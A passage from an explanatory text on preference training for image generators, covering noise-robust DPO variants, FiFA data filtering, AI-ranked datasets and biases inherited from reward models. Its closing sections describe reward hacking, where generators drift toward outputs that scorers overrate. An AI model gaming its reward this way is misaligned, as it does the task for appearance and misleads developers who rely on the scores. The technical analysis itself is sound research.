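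If we know how often labels are flipped, we can correct the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) developed this correction for language models. The correction assumes that every label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped, whatever the pair contains, and that $e$ is below one half.

Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $L(l,w)$ for the loss on the same pair with the images swapped. The aim is to find two constants, $a$ and $b$, such that the combination $a\,L(w,l) + b\,L(l,w)$, averaged over correct and flipped labels, equals the loss with the correct label. For a pair whose true winner is $w$, that average is

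$$\big[(1-e)a + eb\big]\,L(w,l) + \big[(1-e)b + ea\big]\,L(l,w)$$

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives $a = (1-e)/(1-2e)$ and $b = -e/(1-2e)$, and so the robust DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

With $e = 0.2$, the example pair has a robust loss of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.049 - 0.2 \times 3.049}{0.6} = -0.951$$

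when its label is correct, and

$$\frac{0.8 \times 3.049 - 0.2 \times 0.049}{0.6} = 4.049$$

when its label is flipped. The average is $0.8 \times (-0.951) + 0.2 \times 4.049 = 0.049$, which is the loss without any flips.

The table compares this with ordinary DPO and conservative DPO. Conservative DPO is an earlier remedy that adds the two losses, $(1-e)L(w,l) + eL(l,w)$, instead of subtracting one from the other. The last column shows the average gradient weight, where positive values move the policy toward the true winner.

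| Loss at a 20% flip rate | Correct label | Flipped label | Average loss | Average push toward true winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.649 | −0.153 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.649 | 2.449 | 1.009 | −0.273 |
| Robust DPO | −0.951 | 4.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Robust DPO does not detect which labels are wrong. It adds $e/(1-2e)$, or one third in this example, to the gradient weight of every pair, so a flipped pair pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under ordinary DPO. The correction works only because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, and it needs enough similar pairs for the errors to cancel. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as clean data would, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

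One test of robust DPO trained a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. But the conditions were ideal, because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear winner and then flipped labels at random, at a rate they chose.

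Nobody knows the flip rate for real data, and a wrong guess can considerably harm training. In the example, if a developer assumes 20% when the true rate is 10%, the average push toward the true winner is 0.214 instead of 0.047, so training keeps strengthening the preference when it should be almost finished. If the true rate is instead 30%, the average push is −0.119, and training undoes part of what the policy has learned.

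Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out pairs. This can work if errors are random, because random flips lower every model's measured accuracy without changing which model is best. It can fail if errors are systematic. For example, if users always choose the more vivid image, even when it contradicts the prompt, the held-out labels have the same bias, and the model that best reproduces it gets the highest score. A single flip rate also describes such errors poorly, since the rate is near 100% for pairs in which the more vivid image is worse and near zero elsewhere. AI labelers can introduce similar biases, and Pham and colleagues show that treating AI labels as human ones generally biases the DPO loss.

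Some methods for language models therefore estimate the reliability of each pair separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own probability of having a flipped label. A pair with a probability of 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the update can reverse direction. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also separates mistaken labels from near-ties. If the policy strongly favours the rejected answer, the method treats the label as probably flipped. If the policy has no clear preference, the method treats the pair as probably a tie and discourages a large margin between the two answers. Averaged over several models and benchmarks, its answers won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. However, the evidence about each label comes from the policy itself, so a policy that has learned something false could lead the method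 to "correct" labels that were right.

### Adaptive-DPO

Zhang and colleagues' Adaptive-DPO applies a similar idea to images. It looks for what they call minority labels, which include both mistakes and unusual tastes. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorize the exceptions later, so a label is more likely to belong to the minority if the partly trained policy keeps ranking the two images in the opposite order.

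For each pair, the program first calculates how far the policy has shifted toward the recorded winner, $\ell = s(x^l) - s(x^w)$, which is positive when the policy agrees with the label. It does this for $M$ versions of the model: the current one and running averages of its earlier weights. Zhang and colleagues call these versions "annotators".

From these values the program computes two quantities. The first is the average disagreement with the label,

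$$d = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(\rho\,\ell_m)$$

where $\rho$ is a scaling constant. The second, $v$, is the variance of $\ell$ across the versions, which is high when the model keeps changing its estimate for the pair. Their product, $u = v \cdot d$, is the minority score.

The program then gives each pair a weight of

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

For SD1.5, $k_1$ is 10, so a pair with a minority score of 0.1 counts half as much as one with a score of zero. The weight can approach zero but never becomes negative, which means that Adaptive-DPO can ignore a label but cannot reverse it. The complete loss for a pair is

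$$-W \log \sigma(\beta \ell - \Gamma), \qquad \Gamma = k_2 u^2 + c_2$$

When $k_2$ is negative, the offset $\Gamma$ is largest for pairs with low minority scores. The policy needs a larger lead on those pairs before their gradient fades, so it learns more from the labels that look reliable. The program treats $W$ and $\Gamma$ as constants when it calculates the gradient, so the policy cannot lower its loss by changing them.

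Multiplying the two quantities has a drawback. If every version of the model firmly and consistently rejects a label, the variance may be close to zero, and the pair then keeps nearly its full weight. Still, when the researchers flipped 20% of Pick-a-Pic's labels, the share of flipped pairs rose steadily with the minority score.

They compared the two methods on SD1.5, flipping different shares of the training labels. Before any preference training, the model's ImageReward score was −0.15.

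| Labels flipped at random | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

On unaltered labels, robust DPO reached 0.20, only slightly better than Diffusion-DPO. In another comparison, replacing each label with the majority vote of the user and four scorers gave 0.32. SFT on the winners alone gave 0.31. The differences were smaller on SDXL, where Diffusion-DPO reached 0.87, robust DPO 0.93 and Adaptive-DPO 0.95.

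Adaptive-DPO with 30% of the labels flipped scored higher than Diffusion-DPO with none flipped. Either Pick-a-Pic already contained many harmful labels, or the reweighting helps for some other reason. The score depends heavily on the formula for the weight. Two alternative formulas lowered it from 0.43 to 0.21 and 0.07, whereas removing the offset lowered it only to 0.41.

The results on unaltered data are also hard to interpret because the scores come from models of average preference. A method that suppresses minority choices should score well whether those choices were mistakes or reflected legitimate tastes. The tests with randomly flipped labels avoid this problem because most flips create wrong labels, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are not spread evenly over the data.

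### Minority choices as individual taste

A user's earlier choices should help to predict the labels that reflect their taste, but they don't help to predict misclicks. *Personalize at Test Time* provides a test of this, using the choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

A vision-language model marked which of 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, color palettes and moods, were present in 50,000 images. These attributes were compressed into 50 dimensions, and a network was trained to score any image on each dimension. A user's reward for an image is a weighted sum of the 50 scores. The weights come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that user's past choices and, for users with little data, also draw on the average weights of everyone else.

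For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.3% for a single set of weights shared by all users. The advantage ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across groups with different amounts of data. These figures are ordinary accuracy on pairs with a winner and a loser, so they aren't directly comparable with the tie-adjusted 68.0% and 70.5%. Personal weights removed about a quarter of the shared weights' errors, so a method that treated all those errors as noise would have discarded predictable information.

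Part of the gain may have other causes. Consecutive Pick-a-Pic pairs often share a prompt and an image, so if related pairs end up in both the training and test data, the fitted weights may reflect a user's recurring subjects as well as their taste. The 631 users were also the most active, and may have had more definite preferences than occasional visitors.

Two other papers model the preferences of individual users. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model, also trained on Pick-a-Pic, that infers a user's criteria from past choices and writes them down before comparing a new pair. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) uses a separate dataset and 15 rated images from each new user. Its predictor was more accurate than general scorers for individual users' ratings. When it received no information about the user, it was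 also more accurate for average ratings.

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO ignores who made each choice, so its best fit to the 18-to-7 split over the cat girl images gives the more popular image a lead of $\ln(18/7) = 0.94$ in the hidden score. Dropping the seven minority votes would increase that lead and make the model cater more to the majority. That may suit a developer who wants one default style for everyone, but it favors the majority's taste rather than correcting errors.

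*Personalize at Test Time* also generated images for each user, leaving Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusting the initial noise to raise the user's personal reward. GPT-5.5, given a profile based on the user's past choices, preferred these images to the model's ordinary output 63.0% of the time. The images showed no consistent improvement on four general scorers, including PickScore and the aesthetic score, with win rates between 45.4% and 52.0%.

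## Training on a selected subset of pairs

Adaptive-DPO gives doubtful pairs less weight during training. A simpler approach is to discard most of the pairs before training. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a filter called FiFA that kept about 5,000 of the 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. Human raters preferred images from SDXL trained on those pairs to images from SDXL trained on the whole dataset.

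### What a small margin can mean

FiFA selects pairs mostly by their margin, here the difference between the two images' PickScores. Yang and colleagues scored the whole Pick-a-Pic v2 training set and found that most margins were small. This isn't surprising, because PickScores vary little even between quite different generators. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, the average PickScore, multiplied by 100, is 20.82 for SD1.5 and 22.23 for SDXL.

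A small margin may mean that the two images are about equally good and the label is nearly random. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a cat knight. Only one image in the high-margin pair contains a cat, while the images in the low-margin pair differ mostly in style, so another person might easily choose the rejected image.

But PickScore can also fail to detect a difference that the user saw. If someone asks for five candles and picks the image that has five, a scorer that is bad at counting may give both images the same score. The margin can also be small because one image is prettier and the other follows the prompt better, or because people with different tastes disagreed about similar images in PickScore's training data. Discarding a pair loses little information if the user chose at random, but discarding the candle pair removes a correct label that the scorer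 could not have supplied.

### How FiFA scores a pair

For each pair, the program adds three terms:

$$f = \big|r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log \|e(c) - e_k(c)\|$$

The first term is the margin, computed with a reward model $r$ that was trained on the dataset it filters (PickScore for Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 for HPDv2).

The second term, $q(c)$, is the quality of the prompt, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rates from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to favor clear, moderately difficult prompts that could teach a model several concepts, to penalize typos and repeated words, and to give sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts a zero. "A man with a hat" scored 3, while a detailed prompt about a halfling riding a friendly spider scored 9.

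The third term gives higher values to unusual prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector $e(c)$, and the program measures the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, $e_k(c)$, among all the prompts. Near-duplicates are close together, so they get a low value. Yang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

The calculation below uses two invented pairs, with PickScores multiplied by 100. Without this scaling, the margins would be a hundredth as large, and the prompt's rating would almost entirely determine the result.

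| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "a fox in a raincoat selling umbrellas at a night market" | "a man" |
| Winner's and loser's PickScores | 22.9 and 20.1 | 22.4 and 18.8 |
| Margin | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Prompt quality | 8 | 3 |
| Distance to neighbor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.8 + 4 − 0.11 = 6.69 | 3.6 + 1.5 − 0.80 = 4.30 |

Pair B has the larger margin, but pair A ranks higher because of its prompt. The program sorts all pairs by their totals and keeps the top $K$, with at most five pairs per prompt. If that leaves too few pairs, the limit rises to ten.

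The margin is an absolute value, so it ignores which image the user chose. If PickScore gives the rejected image a much higher score, FiFA ranks the pair as highly as it would if the scores were reversed, and it keeps the user's label. The filter therefore retains some pairs where the scores strongly contradict the user's choice. It removes pairs like the candles, where the user preferred one image but PickScore scored the two almost equally.

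FiFA's diversity term approximates how varied the selected prompts are as a group by measuring each prompt's distance from its neighbors in the full dataset. Finding the most varied subset directly would mean searching far too many possible subsets. The filter can therefore drop every prompt from a theme with many similar prompts, even though keeping one or two would have made the selection more varied.

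Yang and colleagues also justify the filter with a theorem from the statistics of experimental design. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of an image's features, with unknown weights. Each comparison gives information about the weights of the features on which the two images differ, so the weights can be estimated from the fewest comparisons when the pairs differ greatly and on many different features. This favors pairs with large margins and varied prompts. The theorem concerns the error in estimating this linear reward, so it can't predict the quality of the images that a diffusion model trained on the pairs will generate.

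### What the filter achieved

The scores below are average PickScores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Model | Training pairs | GPU hours | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | None | – | 20.82 |
| SD1.5 | All 850,000 | 56.2 | 21.19 |
| SD1.5 | 5,000 chosen by FiFA | 13.6 | 21.64 |
| SDXL | None | – | 22.23 |
| SDXL | All 850,000 | 1,760.4 | 22.73 |
| SDXL | 5,000 chosen by FiFA | 18.3 | 22.76 |

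According to the paper's abstract, FiFA trained SDXL with less than 0.5% of the data and 1% of the GPU hours, although the rounded figures in the table imply about 0.6% of the pairs. The two SDXL models have almost the same PickScore, but the difference was clearer in human ratings. On 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, with three raters per prompt, raters preferred the FiFA model's image 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's 37.0%, and the rest were ties. The paper's statement that people preferred FiFA "17% more" is based on this gap.

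Much of the reduction in computation comes from shorter training. The FiFA version of SDXL trained for 100 steps, while the full-data version was a public checkpoint trained for 1,000. Yang and colleagues estimated the checkpoint's GPU hours by timing 20 steps and extrapolating. For SD1.5, the full-data run also used a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 1e-8, compared with 128 and 1e-7 for FiFA. The results therefore reflect differences in training settings as well as the choice of pairs.

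FiFA selected its 5,000 pairs with PickScore, which had already learned from hundreds of thousands of Pick-a-Pic choices, so much of the discarded data still influenced the selection. The result therefore doesn't show that 5,000 human labels are enough. FiFA reduces the compute needed to train the generator, but it still requires a large dataset or a scorer trained on one.

FiFA's results were less consistent on HPDv2, where HPSv2 supplied the margins. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, SDXL's HPSv2 score rose from 26.98 with all pairs to 27.26 with FiFA, but its PickScore fell from 22.32 to 22.24, slightly below the 22.28 of SDXL before DPO. Filtering by one model's margins may favor the qualities that model scores.

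### Harmful prompts in Pick-a-Pic

Despite the app's list of blocked phrases, many unsafe prompts ended up in Pick-a-Pic v2. Training on them affects the images a model generates for ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three prompts: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". Three team members labeled each image as harmful or not by majority vote, looking mainly for nudity and vulgarity. Training on the full dataset raised the share of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt. With FiFA, the share was less than half that of the full-data model and lower than it had been before any preference training.

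Selecting by margin alone lowers the average prompt quality, from 6.81 in the full dataset to 5.71 among the pairs with the largest margins. Adding the quality term with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised it to 7.84. An unsafe prompt gets a quality score of zero, which lowers the pair's score by at most 5 points compared with a perfect prompt, so an unsafe pair with an extremely large margin could still be selected.

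### How much each part contributes

To see which terms matter, Yang and colleagues trained SD1.5 on subsets chosen in different ways and compared the PickScores. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins gave the worst result. Choosing by prompt quality or diversity alone had little effect, but combining both with the margin worked slightly better than using the margin alone. This test favors the margin term because it uses PickScore both to select pairs and to evaluate the trained models.

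Pairs with the largest margins seem especially useful. Removing the top 10% before running FiFA lowered the score considerably. Training on 5,000 pairs worked better than training on more or fewer. Smaller sets probably did worse because the model overfitted to a small number of prompts.

Selecting pairs only by margin changes the mix of prompts as well as their quality. The prompts' vocabulary became less varied. Of two measures based on prompt embeddings, one fell and the other rose. In one comparison on raccoon prompts, the model trained with the diversity term was better at styles such as Van Gogh and abstract cubism. In a separate test on a deliberately repetitive part of the dataset, leaving out the diversity term lowered the score.

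### Adding lower-ranked human pairs

Pham and colleagues estimate the effect of selection more cleanly, because they compared their 5,000 PickScore-selected pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 with 5,000 random ones, all with human labels. SD1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.88 with the selected pairs and 21.75 with the random ones. PixArt-Σ, a transformer-based generator, scored 22.75 and 22.67, respectively.

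These differences are small. On the same test prompts, FiFA beat full-data training of SD1.5 by 0.38 points, while the margin here is 0.13. Part of FiFA's advantage may therefore come from its training settings, although the two filters also differ.

Pham and colleagues then enlarged the human-labeled pool from 5,000 pairs toward 100,000, adding pairs in order of their PickScore ranking. The trained model's PickScore got worse as the pool grew, which agrees with the decline that Yang and colleagues saw beyond 5,000 pairs. Pham and colleagues attribute the worse scores to the lower quality of the added pairs.

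The added pairs might do damage only by taking the place of better ones during training. A standard SD1.5 run in the study lasts 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step, or 128,000 draws in total. If the larger runs kept this schedule, the model saw each pair about 26 times with a pool of 5,000 but only about 1.3 times with a pool of 100,000. One could test this explanation by training longer on the larger pool, so that the model sees the top 5,000 pairs as often as before.

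### Keeping every image but weighting it

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested margins more directly in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. They generated four images per prompt, which gives six possible pairs, and scored the images with ImageReward. Training on the pair with the largest margin worked best, followed by training on all six pairs, then training on the pair with the smallest margin. ImageReward supplied both the labels and the margins, so the experiment doesn't test cases where a person sees a difference that the scorer misses.

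Chen and colleagues explain the result with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first is clearly the best and the others are nearly equal. If all six pairs are used, the second image wins twice and loses once, so at the start of training the net effect is to pull the model toward it. The last image loses all three of its pairs, which push the model away from it three times as hard as the model is pulled toward the second, although the two scores differ by only 0.05.

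Their alternative gives each image a weight equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the effect on the example.

| Image's score | Net weight with all six pairs | Weight from the standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +3 | +1.73 |
| 0.1 | +1 | −0.50 |
| 0.07 | −1 | −0.59 |
| 0.05 | −3 | −0.64 |

The three weak images now have similar weights, and the model moves away from all of them. This method used every image and still outperformed training on only the largest-margin pairs, so small-margin pairs need not be discarded if the loss takes the scores into account.

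Yang and colleagues similarly used the reward scores to soften each label in the DPO loss. FiFA still did better than the alternatives they tested with this loss, including selection by margin alone.

### The opposite rule in language models

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, train language models on pairs with a small implicit reward gap, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. They measure the gap with a model already trained with DPO. Pairs with a small gap still have a substantial gradient weight, while the model has little left to learn from pairs with a large gap. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of their comparisons.

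This doesn't directly contradict FiFA, because FiFA's margin estimates how much two images differ in quality, while the implicit gap shows how far a model's preference has moved during training. A pair with an obvious winner can have a large margin and a small implicit gap if the model hasn't learned the difference yet.

The gradient argument also has limits. The model that selects the pairs usually isn't the one trained on them, and the new model starts with the same gradient weight for every pair. Near-identical answers may also produce a small gradient whatever their weight. Qi and colleagues rank pairs with negative gaps first. For these pairs, the selecting model's ranking is the reverse of the label, so they may include both useful corrections and wrong labels.

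Other work on language models agrees more closely with the image results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split the UltraFeedback dataset into three parts by the difference between the two answers' ratings. Pairs with small differences led to slower training and weaker results. The paper still argues for keeping these pairs but handling them differently.

### From easy pairs to hard ones

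Changing the order of the pairs is another way to use large margins without discarding everything else. In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) start with pairs that have a large reward gap and then add closer ones. They expect the model to learn obvious differences first and subtle ones later. They still drop pairs below a minimum gap to avoid learning the reward model's biases. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* also requires a minimum PickScore gap of 0.02 for its small dataset with photographs as winners, before a final selection of 512 pairs.

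Croitoru and colleagues divide the pairs into five groups by the size of the gap. Training begins with the easiest group and adds another every 400 steps. After 1,600 steps, the remaining 8,400 draw from all five groups, so the curriculum directly affects only the first 16% of training.

Nine people rated images from the different versions of SD1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for match to the prompt was 2.28 before training, 2.82 after ordinary DPO and 3.18 after the curriculum. For aesthetics, ordinary DPO lowered the average from 3.51 to 2.91, while the curriculum raised it to 3.66. The automatic scores changed less. On DrawBench's 200 varied test prompts, the curriculum raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2672 to 0.2681, which is within the variation between runs. The main ablations vary the number of groups and the steps per group but not the minimum gap, so they don't isolate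 the effect of the order.

In a later version, *Curriculum-DPO++*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) train more parameters as the pairs get harder. They reason that a large network may overfit to the easy pairs if all of it can change from the start. They first train only the innermost layers, using small added weight matrices, then gradually include more layers and enlarge the matrices. With this method, SD1.5's aesthetic score on DrawBench was 5.88, up from 5.71 with the original curriculum. Adding layers accounted for more of the gain than enlarging the matrices.

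The same paper also describes a way to rank difficulty without a reward model. The generator makes the winner from the full prompt and the loser from a prompt embedding with some of its values set to zero. Training starts with losers made with 90% of the embedding zeroed, which are usually easy to recognize, and ends with losers made with only 10% zeroed. For simple prompts about animals, this raised SD1.5's text-alignment score from 0.680 to 0.747, compared with 0.774 when a reward model ranked the images. The label depends on how the generator made each image, so it can be wrong when the zeroed embedding produces the better one.

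## Pairs ranked by reward models

FiFA and similar filters use a reward model to decide which human-labeled pairs to keep. A reward model can also pick the winner of each pair. Training on a model's judgments instead of people's is called AI feedback. Developers of language models had studied it in depth by 2024, but Karthik and colleagues knew of only preliminary attempts for image generators. They used AI feedback to build Syn-Pic, a dataset of ranked images, without any new human labels.

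### How Syn-Pic ranks four images

Karthik and colleagues generated four images for each of the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2, one each from SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. They then scored all 232,000 images with five reward models (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward).

The five models use different scales, so a plain average of their scores would mostly reflect whichever scale varies most. Syn-Pic counts wins instead. For each reward model, the program compares every image with the three others for the same prompt, and the image with the higher score gets a win. With $n$ reward models and $k$ images, an image with $C_i$ wins has the win rate

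$$\phi(x_i) = \frac{C_i}{n\,(k-1)}$$

With five reward models and four images, an image can have at most 15 wins. The table shows an example with invented scores for the prompt "two owls under a red umbrella".

| | SDXL | SD3-Medium | PixArt-Σ | Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| MPS | 11.0 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| PickScore | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 22.4 |
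| VQAScore | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Wins | 4 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Win rate | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Rank | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The PixArt-Σ image comes first because every reward model ranks it first or second. The SD3-Medium image has a high VQAScore, possibly because it is the only one with exactly two owls. But counting wins ignores the size of a lead, so SD3-Medium's lead of 0.22 over the next image counts as one win, the same as SDXL's lead of 0.07 over Stable Cascade.

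The ranking can also contradict most of the reward models. Three of the five rank the Stable Cascade image above the SD3-Medium image, but SD3-Medium ranks higher overall because the other two rank it first and Stable Cascade last.

RankDPO, the training method Karthik and colleagues propose for this data, weights the six pairs in each ranking differently. A pair gets more weight if its two images' win rates are far apart and if the difference in rank is near the top of the list.

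Wang and colleagues tested how much the size of the rating gap between images matters, using their own loss and PickScore's ratings of the images in Pick-a-Pic v2. SD1.5 reached an ImageReward score of 0.81 when trained on the actual ratings and 0.58 when trained on evenly spaced ranks. It reached 0.78 when only the best image for each prompt was marked, so most of the useful information came from knowing which image was best. Evenly spaced ranks may do worse because they exaggerate small differences among the remaining images, as in Chen and colleagues' example of four images.

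### Separating the effect of the labels from that of the images

To compare ways of labeling, Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL on several versions of the data and tested it on DPG-Bench, a set of detailed prompts that average 67 words. The DSG score measures how well the images follow the prompt. A program turns the prompt into questions, a model answers them from the image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Q-Align, a vision-language model trained to judge aesthetics, rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

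| Training of SDXL | DSG score | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| SFT on the winners | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2, human labels | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five reward models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, images from SDXL only | 78.40 | 0.74 |
| RankDPO, images from four generators | 79.26 | 0.81 |

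Training on Syn-Pic, whose pairs were ranked by five reward models, beat training on the human-labelled pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2 by 2.10 points. The datasets also contain different images, so this doesn't show that reward models judge images better than people do. Pick-a-Pic's images are older and half as wide, and there are about a million of them, compared with Syn-Pic's 232,000. Karthik and colleagues take the result as evidence that image quality matters. A fair test of the labels would have people and reward models judge the same pairs.

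The runs with random labels, HPSv2.1 labels and labels from all five reward models use the same kind of images. Replacing random labels with labels from all five models adds 3.18 points, about three quarters of the total gain of 4.19. Most of the improvement therefore depends on knowing which image is better.

The other point or so is harder to explain. Random labels mark the worse image as preferred as often as the better one, so the updates should roughly cancel, however good the images are. *Follow-Your-Preference++* included a similar control for inpainting and found almost no effect. Training on randomly labeled pairs changed the average GPT-4 rating on BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark, from 79.4 to 79.2 for one model and from 83.9 to 83.5 for another.

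The gain from random labels could thus be variation between training runs. If chance can change a run's score by a full point, the 0.80-point advantage of five reward models over HPSv2.1 alone is weak evidence that using five is better. HPSv2.1 labels also gave slightly better visual quality.

SFT on the winners reached 76.56, almost the same as DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. This gain comes from imitation alone, which works because many of the winners come from models that follow prompts better than SDXL does (SD3-Medium has a DSG score of 85.54). Adding the losers raised the score by another 2.28 points.

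Karthik and colleagues also built a version of the dataset from SDXL's own images, varying only the random seed. Training on this version kept about four fifths of the gain in DSG score, but visual quality rose by only 0.02 instead of 0.09. Apparently, a model can learn to follow prompts better from its own best and worst images, but needs examples from elsewhere to change its look. SD3-Medium is an unlikely source of the new look, because its visual quality score is only 0.67, lower than SDXL's before training. PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade are more likely sources. Images from different generators also differ more from each other than images from different seeds do, which could strengthen the training signal even if SDXL doesn't imitate the other generators.

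All the scores in the table come from automatic judges, but in a user study on 450 of the DPG-Bench prompts, people also preferred the RankDPO version of SDXL to both the original and the version trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. SD3-Medium's score rose too, from 85.54 to 86.78, even though the model had already been trained with DPO.

### What the dataset cost

Karthik and colleagues estimate that generating the images cost $185.60 and labeling them cost less than $20, for a total of about $200, compared with nearly $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic v2. Generation and labeling took 10 days on one A100 data-center GPU, and training SDXL took about 6 more. Comparing the images with GPT-4o would have cost over $450 for image processing alone.

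The estimate leaves out the human choices used to train the reward models. Someone who downloads PickScore doesn't have to collect those choices again, but the pairs it labels will reflect the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users.

### Tastes that reward models pass on

*Follow-Your-Preference++* shows that the choice of reward model can strongly affect the result. It trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, with DPO and compared nine reward models while keeping everything else the same. For each prompt, the inpainting model generated 16 candidates, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the winner and the loser.

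BrushNet produced bright, crowded images with vivid colors when trained on labels from HPSv2, and dimmer, simpler, more muted images when trained on labels from PickScore. GPT-4 rated the color of the HPSv2 version at 81.3 out of 100 and the PickScore version at 70.6. The difference was much smaller for FLUX.1 Fill, which scored 71.0 with HPSv2 labels and 69.8 with PickScore labels.

The researchers looked for the cause in the human data. They had GPT-4 rate the images in 1,000 pairs from HPDv2, which HPSv2 learned from, and 1,000 from Pick-a-Pic. In HPDv2, the winners scored 4.1 points higher than the losers for color and 3.6 points higher for composition. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. The HPDv2 gaps fit the instructions to its labelers, which put an image's looks before its match to the prompt. The Pick-a-Pic results explain PickScore less well, because a color difference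 near zero should not push a scorer's ratings either way. Something else must explain why PickScore gives muted images higher scores.

Whether PickScore's or HPSv2's bias does less harm depends on the model being trained. BrushNet's images are already vivid, and GPT-4 preferred the version trained with PickScore labels (82.7, compared with 79.9 for HPSv2 labels). FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and HPSv2 labels worked slightly better for it (84.7, compared with 84.2 for PickScore labels).

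*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored photographs of faces with the neutral caption "a photo of a face" and found that PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 tended to give more attractive faces higher scores. ImageReward was the least affected, and a more detailed caption removed its bias. The paper suggests this is because, of the datasets behind these models, ImageReward's had the labeling instructions that put the least weight on personal taste.

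*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally rank images of White people highest. The paper also tested adjusting images directly to raise their scores, which exaggerates whatever a scorer favors. With HPS or ImageReward, images of diverse people converged on White subjects. PickScore led to the largest increases in exposed skin and in images classified as sexual or otherwise unsafe. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect after training on all of Pick-a-Pic. DPO on fixed pairs pushes a model less strongly toward these preferences than direct adjustment pushes images, but each preference can still decide a label when two images are otherwise close.

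### Over-optimization through labels

Reward over-optimization, also called reward hacking, is best known from reinforcement learning, where training can keep pushing a generator toward images that the scorer overrates. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a typical case. The training reward and a separate PickScore check rose together at first, but later PickScore stalled or fell. By then the generator had begun to add people the prompt didn't mention and to drift toward anime whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic style.

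With fixed pairs, the policy can't search in this way, because the reward model never scores its new images. But choosing the best and worst of many candidates is also a search. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an unrelated bias, such as one toward vivid color, and that both are normally distributed across candidates with equal variance. On average, half of any gap in score then comes from the bias. The gap between the highest and lowest score averages 2.06 standard deviations with 4 candidates and 3.53 with 16. Going from 4 to 16 candidates therefore makes the average difference in quality about 70% larger, but it does the same to the difference in color, and the preferred image is the more vivid one in nearly every pair.

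*Follow-Your-Preference++* observed this kind of failure. With HPSv2 labels, adding candidates and training pairs kept raising the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but GPT-4's ratings fell considerably in the later stages. The other three scorers evidently shared enough of HPSv2's biases that their scores didn't reveal the problem. If the trained model then generates new candidates for the same reward model to label, these biases can grow with each round.

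### When several reward models help

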